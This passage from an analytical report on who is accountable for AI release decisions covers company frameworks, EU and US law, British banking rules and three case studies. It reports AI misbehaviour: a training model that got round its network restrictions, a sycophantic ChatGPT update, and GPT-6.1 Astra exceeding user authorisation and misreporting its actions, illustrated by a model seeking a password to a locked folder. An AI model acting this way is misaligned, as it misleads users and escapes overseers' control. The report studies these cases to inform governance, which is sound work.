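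OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release to others. A model must pass a safety review to move to the next stage. This is an improvement on rules that concentrate on release, because staff can object before the company has spent months preparing a launch.

OpenAI added that its decisions at these stages "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. That wording may simply keep routine cases from reaching the group, but if project leaders can choose whether to consult it, the most confident may consult it least. OpenAI appears not to have published a rewritten Preparedness Framework yet, so the 2025 appendix seems to be its fullest public account of who decides.

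### Three lines of defence

Many companies outside AI divide risk management into three "lines of defence". *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) suggests how AI companies could use the same model. The first line is the people who build and sell a product. They are responsible for its risks because they create them and can change the product. The second line is specialists, such as risk managers and safety staff, who advise and challenge the product teams. The third line is internal audit, which checks everyone else's work and reports to the board.

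This model would help with the hypothetical companion chatbot. Its product head would be responsible for the risk of emotional dependence, even though nobody had put it on the testers' list, because product teams are responsible for their product's risks by default. Safety staff would ask him what else could go wrong, and an auditor would check that they had. For the ten engineering teams, safety staff would add up the separate risks, and the auditor would check the total.

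At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group does much of the work the model assigns to the second line, though the chief executive it advises also appoints it. For the third line, outside auditors check the company's security, and OpenAI's lawyers and compliance staff review whether risk managers follow the governance framework. But the published procedure for release decisions gives no role to an internal auditor who reports to the board. Such an auditor might have asked in June 2026 which models OpenAI was not monitoring.

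Under their new agreements, METR and other outside assessors could fill part of this gap. They may notice things that a company's own auditors have come to accept, but they will probably know less about how its staff really work. Apollo's short stay and restricted contact with employees will make it harder for Apollo to learn this.

The three-lines model can also lead each group to rely on the others. A product team may take fewer precautions because safety staff will check its work, and the safety staff may assume that an auditor will catch what they miss. A British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded in 2013 that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security. It found that responsibilities had become blurred and that risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making the money. Dave and Kate, the ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study,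 probably faced a similar problem.

### A name, a date, a number and a tested stop

*Who Can Say No?*, the October 2026 paper by Rosenbacke and colleagues, asks every company to state publicly who can stop a model and who answers for letting it go ahead. This is simpler than asking for a complete system of risk management. A good answer must include a decision owner, the date when the arrangement takes effect, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested in front of independent observers. A company that has done neither should say so.

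The owner must be a person, not a committee or a job title. The number might be how many decisions the company recorded, how many were challenged, or how long the checks took. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, because a company where objections can change decisions should rarely need an emergency stop.

They also want companies to publish two "clocks", how long it takes to build a model and how long it takes to check one. A company that finishes a model every six weeks but needs eight weeks to check each one will build eight or nine models a year and check only six or seven. Its executives would then have to release some models unchecked, pay for more checking or slow down. Publishing the clocks would at least make it hard for them to pretend they had no choice.

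OpenAI does fairly well on this test. Its framework carries a date, and the chief executive is responsible for release decisions, so the decision-maker is easy to identify unless he designates someone else. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI has also used a stop, halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got round its network restrictions on 20 September. It has since built a control room that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

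The 35-second figure measures only what Rosenbacke and colleagues call technical control, the ability to stop a system. Institutional control depends on whether a particular person has the information, authority, independence and time to use that ability. An engineer who sees an alert at three in the morning needs to know whether she may order the stop herself. If she has to wake a manager first, stopping the system may take much longer than 35 seconds.

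Naming individuals may give the public a scapegoat. Elish's work on moral crumple zones shows how easily people blame the person nearest an accident, and a name in an official record would make that person even easier to find. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the name should keep responsibility for decisions from getting lost in a committee, not make one person answer for a whole institution's failure. Under their proposal, the named owner must be senior, and the written record must also show other people's parts in the decision. An outside supervisor would read the full record, while the public would see a summary without the objectors' names, so that junior staff could object safely.

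Companies that meet these conditions answer much of the objection. A full record would also correct the pattern Bartling and Fischbacher found in Zurich, where people who delegated an unfair choice avoided most of the punishment for it. If an executive sets a target that is nearly impossible to meet safely, the record should include both the target and the name of the engineer who met it, because publishing only the name would make matters worse.

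The executive named as the owner of a release decision may also become too cautious. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model would be 50 times as bad for the public as needlessly delaying a safe one. If a needless delay counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm to the public is 0.5 units from releasing the model and 0.99 from holding it back, so the company should release it. But suppose the executive would lose her career if the model did harm, and she considers that 200 times as bad as the trouble a needless delay would cause her. If that trouble counts as 1 unit, her expected loss is 2 units if she releases the model and 0.99 if she doesn't, so she holds it back.

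To avoid this, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that reviewers judge the decision rather than its outcome. The reviewers would ask whether the owner had disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warnings in writing and not retaliated against critics. If they cleared nine in ten careful owners after an accident, the executive's expected loss from releasing the model would fall from 2 units to 0.2, and she would release it. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare judging by outcome to judging surgeons by their death rates, which rewards those who refuse the sickest patients.

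Reviewers would find this difficult after a disaster. Baron and Hershey showed in 1988 that people think worse of the same medical decision when they learn that the patient did badly. So naming owners would probably cause some needless delays. Those delays may be acceptable at a company where executives now have an incentive to rush, because they earn bonuses for launches while other people suffer most of the harm.

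Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older safeguards in other fields and found that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. They conclude that one laboratory could start alone by publishing its answers, and that contracts and laws could later give outsiders the power to stop a model. But successful safeguards are easier to find than abandoned ones, so these cases are weak evidence of how often such small starts succeed. Still, a company would risk little by trying, since it can publish a name and two time limits without revealing to rivals how its models work.

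Much would depend on which decisions the company had to record. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record to include the earlier choices that make a release almost inevitable. But the company would decide, at least at first, which choices were important enough to include. Before July 2026, OpenAI might well have thought that leaving one model unmonitored was too minor to record.

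## What the law assigns, and to whom

A company that writes its own safety rules can decide what to leave out. Laws limit that freedom, but the main AI laws at the end of 2026 assign duties to companies and mostly let each company divide the work among its staff.

### Providers and deployers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act gives different duties to companies that supply AI systems and companies that use them. Under the definition quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 25*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* defines a deployer as one that uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. An engineer employed by one of these companies is neither a provider nor a deployer.

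Providers have the heavier duties, especially for "high-risk" systems such as those that sort job applications. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company can become a provider without building anything if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, a recruitment agency that licenses a general chatbot and sets it to rank applicants becomes the provider of the resulting system, because it chose the new purpose. The agency is also the deployer. Shoosmiths' *EU AI Act defining key roles in the value chain* explains that a company that modifies a system and then uses it has both roles.

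The chatbot's maker is then no longer the provider of the agency's system, but it must still supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the agency access for testing. This would prevent some of the loss of knowledge that Hopkins and colleagues described in AI supply chains. The maker owes no such help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception is understandable, since no maker can prepare documents for every possible use. But an agency that ignores the restriction takes on a provider's duties without any right under Article 25 to the information it needs to fulfil them.

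The rules differ for the general-purpose models that such chatbots run on. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) reports that the Act does not settle who is responsible when someone modifies a model, and describes a test based on computing power. A company may become the provider of a new model if it modifies an existing one using a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much a modification matters, because a small amount of extra training can change how a chatbot treats lonely users.

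The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The duties on general-purpose models already apply, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Four jobs inside the company

Once the high-risk duties apply, Article 17 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to set out the responsibilities of their managers and other staff. The EU already has a more detailed scheme for developers of the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security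 Chapter* reproduces. Signatories commit to defining responsibility for systemic risks at every level of the organisation. The code separates four functions and suggests who should perform each.

| Function | What it involves | Who performs it in the suggested arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risks | A board committee or another independent body |
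| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the owners, including by assessing risks | An executive who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

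This arrangement is close to the three lines of defence that Schuett proposed, but it adds a role for the board and puts an executive who isn't responsible for launching products in charge of the second line. A company that adopts the whole arrangement, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have met this part of the commitment. It may instead choose another arrangement that suits its structure, so the code does not strictly require a separate risk executive.

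Under the code, a company's management bodies must also make sure that everyone with one of these responsibilities has appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Safety staff often complain that they lack such resources. Leike said that his team at OpenAI lacked computing power, and a team in the same position could now appeal to this commitment. Staff and management could still disagree about what is "appropriate", but staff can more easily win that argument when the company has already promised to provide resources.

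The code does less to identify who made a particular decision. After a serious incident, the company must report the chain of events, the model's part in it and any failed safeguards, but it does not have to say who approved the release. The AI Office, which enforces these rules, can ask for the company's records of "key decisions" in managing risk, though whether those records name anyone depends on how the company keeps them.

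Incident reporting could still cover serious harm to mental health, which companies' own frameworks mostly miss. A developer must report such harm within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. If the imaginary companion chatbot ran on a model with systemic risk, and a user's dependence on it led to a breakdown, someone at the developer would have to report it to the AI Office. That duty would apply only after the harm had happened and the developer had heard about it.

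Regulators can also leave tasks unassigned. The chapter's lead drafters warned in an accompanying statement that AI Office staff faced so many urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier of AI. They recommended a special unit to do this. They also wanted a dedicated channel for whistleblowers because they thought existing legal protection was limited.

### Three American states

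California, Illinois and New York have each passed a law on the most capable models. The laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The details below come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

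| | California, SB 53 | Illinois, SB 315 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | January 2027 |
| Who owes the duties | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Highest penalty for breaking its main rules | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
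| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | Yes | No |
| Special protection for safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes | No |
| People the developer must name to the state | None | Three contacts for inquiries | Three contacts for inquiries |

All three laws require large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews risks when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and the internal governance that makes this process work. None of the laws specifies who should make the decision. Because the laws also make a company's promises legally binding, its lawyers have a reason to keep them vague. For example, a statement that the company "may consider" pausing development is almost impossible to violate.

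The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum of $1 million is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest company in this group, which takes in $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A product head is unlikely to delay a major launch over a $1 million penalty alone, though a company could commit several violations at once, and executives may worry more about bad publicity or a separate lawsuit.

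California's law does more for individual staff by protecting employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager or certain colleagues that the company poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or has broken this law, if they have reasonable cause to believe it. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for these reports, send monthly updates to anyone who has used it, and tell officers and directors every quarter what has been reported.

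An employee who sues must first show that retaliation probably contributed to the company's action against her, such as her dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule suits disputes in which an employer has both a lawful reason and an unlawful motive, because the employer usually holds most of the evidence. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that these employees can also ask a court for an injunction and recover their legal fees.

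The special protection is narrow. It covers an engineer who designs a chatbot's reward only if her job also includes managing these risks, although California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a violation. The legislature also removed contractors from the bill. The list of people to whom protected employees may speak does not include outside researchers or nonprofits, so the law would probably not protect a safety researcher dismissed only for talking to METR. Most harms to users do not count as catastrophic, because the danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with making a biological weapon.

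Illinois' law, signed in July 2026, copies much of this but creates no right to sue, so an employee there would have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act. New York's act has no whistleblower protection (DLA Piper, 2026). It also expressly leaves developers free to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm. This is fair to a developer whose customer deliberately removed a safeguard, but it does not help decide which of several people at the developer should be held responsible.

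New York lawmakers went further in June 2025, passing a bill that required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*. Pozza, Scott and White recount that the governor then negotiated changes, which she signed in March 2026. The amended text no longer contains this requirement. Developers must name contacts to receive inquiries from officials, but a junior lawyer could fill that role without attending a release meeting.

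Illinois partly restores the idea by requiring audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this requirement a significant step beyond the other two laws. The auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementing them. An auditor could therefore find that a company has appointed a risk owner who cannot delay a launch. The company must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions for trade secrets and security.

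The law does not explicitly prohibit a company from giving that person too little power. The lead auditor must sign the report, but no executive has to sign anything comparable about the company's controls. A company that pays for a critical report every year and changes nothing would mainly risk embarrassment, unless the auditor also found that the company had broken its own framework.

### Federal plans and the White House accord

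Federal rules could displace the state laws. President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI little more than a week before New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state's statute, so the administration has also promoted a comprehensive federal law. In July 2026, DLA Piper described a proposal for the federal government to license and oversee the organisations that audit AI developers. No federal law appears to have displaced the three state laws by December 2026.

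California's law provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Illinois will let developers comply by following federal rules instead, but only if those rules include independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the ones Illinois requires. If Congress overrode the state laws completely, whistleblower protections and audit requirements would depend on what, if anything, it enacted instead.

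On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The public knows which executives signed it, but no court can penalise a company for breaking it, and it places no duty on the engineers who would have to make the controls work.

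### Named managers in British banks

A legislature can require a company to name in advance the people who are responsible, as British banking law does. After the financial crisis, the parliamentary commission that criticised the three lines of defence also complained that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016. A bank must get a regulator's approval for each senior manager, state in writing what that person is responsible for, and keep a map of how the responsibilities fit together.

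When a bank breaks a rule, regulators can punish the manager responsible for that area if he failed to take the steps a reasonable person in his position would have taken. They can do so even if he did not cause the breach or know about it, but they must prove that he did too little. Parliament had first planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped that requirement before the regime began.

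A case at the British bank TSB resembles the problems AI companies face. In 2018 the bank moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed and left many people unable to use their accounts. Carlos Abarca, its chief information officer, had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready. His post made him responsible for checking those assurances, and in 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of Britain's bank regulators, fined him £81,620 for not doing enough to check them. Many of the engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed similarly trusted the company before or after theirs in the supply chain.

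The case shows that a regulator can hold a technical executive responsible for a supplier's work, but it is weak evidence of deterrence. Suppose an executive would earn an extra £100,000 by launching a system on time, a careless launch has a 10 per cent chance of failing badly, and regulators punish the responsible executive after one in five such failures. His chance of punishment is 2 per cent, so a fine the size of Abarca's has an expected cost of about £1,600. Even if the punishment also ended a career worth £2 million, the expected cost would be only about £42,000, so a selfish executive would still launch. To deter him, the regime would have to make punishment more likely or tie his bonus to what happens after the launch.

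Regulators have fined few people under the regime, perhaps because managers became more careful or because regulators rarely pursued them. Banks also had to hold more capital and delay some bonuses during the same period, so nobody can tell from the number of failures alone how much the named responsibilities contributed. The regime's clearest benefit may be that a manager who reads his own statement of responsibilities knows what to ask about before anything goes wrong.

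### The Volkswagen convictions

Volkswagen fitted millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test, but on the road they emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the rules allowed. US regulators exposed the cheating in September 2015, and in 2017 the company pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

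Prosecutors also charged individuals. James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the software, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 40 months in prison in 2017. Oliver Schmidt, a manager who misled US regulators, was sentenced to seven years. Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, received a suspended sentence in 2023 after admitting that he let sales of the cars continue. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison.

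These cases show that engineers, as well as their employers, can be held responsible for what they build. Liang's employer wanted cars that would pass the test, but that did not excuse him for helping to deceive the regulator. An engineer who falsified a model's safety results could face similar charges if the company used those results to mislead investors or the government.

The Volkswagen prosecutions offer much less guidance on the companion chatbot. The Volkswagen defendants took part in a deception that was already illegal, and prosecutors had documents and witnesses to prove what they knew. The chatbot's engineers trained it to meet an openly stated target, and may have honestly doubted that it would harm anyone. A criminal law strict enough to cover them would also frighten engineers who make ordinary mistakes, and they might hide problems they would otherwise report.

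The convictions also do not show how well prison deters. The cheating went on for years because the people involved apparently thought they would not get caught, and the sentences came only after regulators had found the software. Carmakers have behaved differently since 2015 partly because regulators introduced tests on real roads, which are harder to cheat. Liang's prison term and Stadler's suspended sentence do not show that courts punish engineers more than executives, because the two men were convicted of different conduct in different countries, and a German court sent Volkswagen's former head of diesel development to prison for four and a half years.

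### Whether duties on companies are enough

Critics can argue that company-wide duties don't change how a company divides work internally. A developer could satisfy New York's law with a well-written framework, prompt reports and three points of contact, while its product head still sets the target and its safety staff have no way to delay a launch. If the state fines the company, the shareholders pay, and the product head may already have collected his bonus and moved to a competitor.

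The usual reply is that the company is best placed to assign responsibility. It knows who understands each model and can change people's jobs when the technology changes, whereas a legislature would have to guess. A law that made the "head of testing" answer for every release would put the duty on the wrong person in a company where the head of research chooses the tests. It could even create a "moral crumple zone", in which someone takes the blame for decisions they had little control over.

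This is a good reason to let companies choose who holds each responsibility, but it does not show that they will choose well. An executive who designs the arrangement has an incentive to give the unpleasant duties to someone else, and in the Zurich experiment people who could pass on an unfair decision avoided most of the blame for it. Fines could change that incentive if they were large and likely enough, but the penalties for breaking the state laws' main rules are at most $3 million per violation, which is probably too little.

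The British regime avoids much of this conflict because the bank decides who is responsible for what, but must write it down and show it to a regulator. Legislators could adopt this approach for AI without the fines, by requiring each large developer to file the name of the person who approves releases, the harms that person must consider, and the name of anyone who can stop a launch. The product head at the companion chatbot's maker would then have to say before the launch whether emotional dependence was his responsibility, and if he said no, the regulator could ask whose it was.

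## Reports on product releases

Without such a filing, outsiders have to use companies' explanations, journalists' interviews and court records to work out who approved an AI product. These sources describe three decisions in fair detail. OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, Meta approved rules that let its chatbots talk romantically with children, and OpenAI chose not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

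### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users complained at once that it praised almost everything they said. One asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the problem, reported that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

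OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains that engineers train a model by scoring its replies on several "reward signals", such as whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful, and then making high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, they added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

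Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose the model can answer the question about the cafe honestly or flatteringly, and each reply gets a score out of ten on each signal.

| Reply | Main signal | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Flattering | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 6.6 |

Raising the weight of ratings from 20 to 40 per cent makes training favour the flattering reply over the honest one. Both signals are reasonable to use, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI's engineers had tested each change separately, and each had looked beneficial. As with the ten teams and their separate 1 per cent risks, someone needed to assess the combined effect.

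Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe the decision inside the company, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. His product team had made daily and weekly return rates an important measure of success. Engineers produced many versions of the model, kept the few with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions. According to four employees, users preferred a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

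A spokeswoman for OpenAI defended the measure by saying that people return to a product they find useful. People also return to a product they can't do without. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of users show heightened attachment. At that rate, a test on 10,000 people would include about 15 such users, and each of them would improve the result by coming back every day.

OpenAI also asked experienced staff to talk to the model, which it calls a "vibe check". A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and agree with users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. In OpenAI's milder account, nobody explicitly flagged flattery during the hands-on tests, but some testers worried more about tone and style, and some said the model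 "felt" slightly off.

Both versions could be accurate, because staff can discuss a problem on Slack without recording it as a test result. The difference matters because an executive can easily dismiss a vague dislike of the tone as a matter of taste, but a warning that the model flatters people gives him a specific reason to wait.

The testers had no figures to support their unease, because OpenAI's release process did not include a test for flattery. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work did not yet feed into release decisions, and the tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users. The staff who investigated misuse were looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, not for users in distress. As a result, almost no one was responsible for the risk to these users. Gretchen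 Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Around 2020, she had tested how an earlier model answered questions about suicide and eating disorders, when lonely people were already using it through a companion app.

OpenAI considered holding HH back because of the testers' comments but released it because users had liked it. It now says this was "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison agreed on the day OpenAI published its account. He thought the company's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results outweigh the vibe checks (Willison, 2025).

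The decision had some justification. A product head who blocked every version that a few colleagues disliked would release very little, and the colleagues might have just preferred the old tone. But the testers were judging whether the model behaved as OpenAI had said it should, and no amount of A/B test data on what users enjoyed could settle that.

Neither account names the person who gave final approval. OpenAI writes that "we" decided to launch and that interpreting user feedback is "ultimately our responsibility". Turley oversaw the update and helped lead the repair, so he probably had a large say in the decision, but that doesn't prove he made it alone.

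OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even small updates. Most importantly, it promised to treat problems such as deception and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It did not say who could block the launch. A tester who feels the same unease next time will have a better argument, but may still have to persuade someone who would meet a target by launching the model.

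Withdrawing HH was also a release decision, but it got much less attention. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too flattering, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it probably played little part in most of these cases. The cases do not prove that any version caused the crises, but they are a good reason to ask why OpenAI considered GG acceptable.

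In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as its standard model. GPT-5 agreed with users less, and outside psychiatrists judged it safer, but some users found it cold. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. OpenAI had improved its tests, but its staff still had much the same kind of target. Turley's message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

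### Meta's rules for talking to children

In August 2025, Reuters revealed a Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors used it to decide which replies were acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. One passage allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the Reuters story as carried by Global News. The rules also let chatbots praise a child's looks, but barred them from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

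According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, yet the company disowned one of them as soon as a journalist asked about it. The rule may have been approved because each department answered a different question. A lawyer might have checked whether the rules broke the law, a policy specialist whether they fitted the company's position on free speech, and an engineer whether contractors could apply them consistently. All three could have done their jobs properly without anyone deciding whether a chatbot ought to flirt with a child. This explanation works less well for the chief ethicist, whose job presumably included that question.

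Requiring several approvals can also make each reader less careful. Suppose four departments review a long document, and each has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a bad passage. If they read it independently, the chance that all four miss it is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. If they rely on one another and each department's chance of noticing drops to 10 per cent, that figure rises to about 66 per cent. The company would then do better with one reader who had a 50 per cent chance of noticing the passage and knew that nobody else would check.

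But the reviewers may have noticed the passages. Whoever wrote separate examples of acceptable and unacceptable ways to describe a child had thought about where to draw the line. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibited content that sexualises children. He said the company had removed them, and admitted that it had enforced those policies inconsistently. A contractor who followed the document could hardly have known that a passage Meta's own lawyers had approved contradicted Meta's policy.

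Meta later changed its chatbots so they would not have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm*.

More evidence came from a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, brought against Meta in 2023 over harm to children on its platforms. In November 2025 he won a dispute with the company over including its chatbot records in the case, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). A January 2026 court filing made public some of Meta's internal messages, which show that safety staff objected around the time Meta launched its companion chatbots in early 2024, as Reuters reported in DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors, court filing* (2026).

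In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic chatbots that played characters under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that. All three held senior jobs that covered this risk, so Meta cannot say that its experts raised no objection.

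The messages are also the best evidence of who set the goal. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted Meta to emphasise choice, avoid censorship and be "less restrictive than proposed". In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the AI group's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision".

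Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking" documents, and pointed out that even these recorded limits set by Zuckerberg. In February an employee had written that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. These limits do make his position look more restrictive than the attorney general suggested. But the instruction to block "explicit" conversations did not cover older teenagers, or the romantic or sensual but non-explicit conversations that the written standards permitted.

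None of the messages that Reuters described came from Zuckerberg himself. The remark about parental controls is an employee's report of what other managers said he had decided. He may well have decided it, but a safety employee who hears "Mark decision" from a manager cannot easily check whether the chief executive considered her objection, or even heard it. With a signed record of the decision and the objections to it, she could have checked, and Zuckerberg would have seen which risks he was accepting.

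Several people had some responsibility for the chatbots' effect on children. Safety staff had a duty to warn about it but could not stop the launch. The AI group's leaders could change the product but said their superior had made the key decision. Four sets of reviewers had approved the rules. Zuckerberg had the authority to prevent the harm and, as chief executive, was accountable for the product. The published messages do not show that anyone below him had both the duty and the power to protect teenagers from that harm.

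*Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Damon McCoy told the court in February 2026 that internal documents showed Meta had released chatbot features without proper testing. On 24 March a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty came to $375 million. News From The States reports that Meta said it would appeal. The jury was considering how Meta had described the risks of its social media platforms, so the penalty was not for the chatbot standards.

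In August, the judge briefly addressed the chatbots in the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court. He observed that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how often teenagers got round its safety tools, yet had expressed "exasperated surprise" that people did not use its chatbots as instructed. He held that the company should have expected such use. For five years, Meta must stop users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots, and stop adults there from using them to simulate such conversations with minors. It must report to the court twice a year. The order gives these duties to Meta as a company, and Meta can choose which employees carry them out.

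### A model that failed its tests

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was a successor to GPT-6 Astra, already on sale, and was intended to handle more complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without asking them, and did not always report accurately what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal, the first to report the decision, did not name. All these reports rely on the Wall Street Journal's article, so their agreement adds little confirmation.

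Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved in other ways and was less prone to "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard.

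These results may be connected, because a model that has learned to keep trying will look for ways round obstacles, some of which may be deliberate restrictions. Suppose a user asks a model to tidy some company files and one folder is locked. An insufficiently persistent model stops, a good one asks for permission, and an overly persistent one looks for a password. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes OpenAI as choosing between more persistence and less unauthorised behaviour. The GPT-4o update involved a similar conflict between pleasing users and being honest with them, but in 2025 OpenAI had measured only whether users were pleased.

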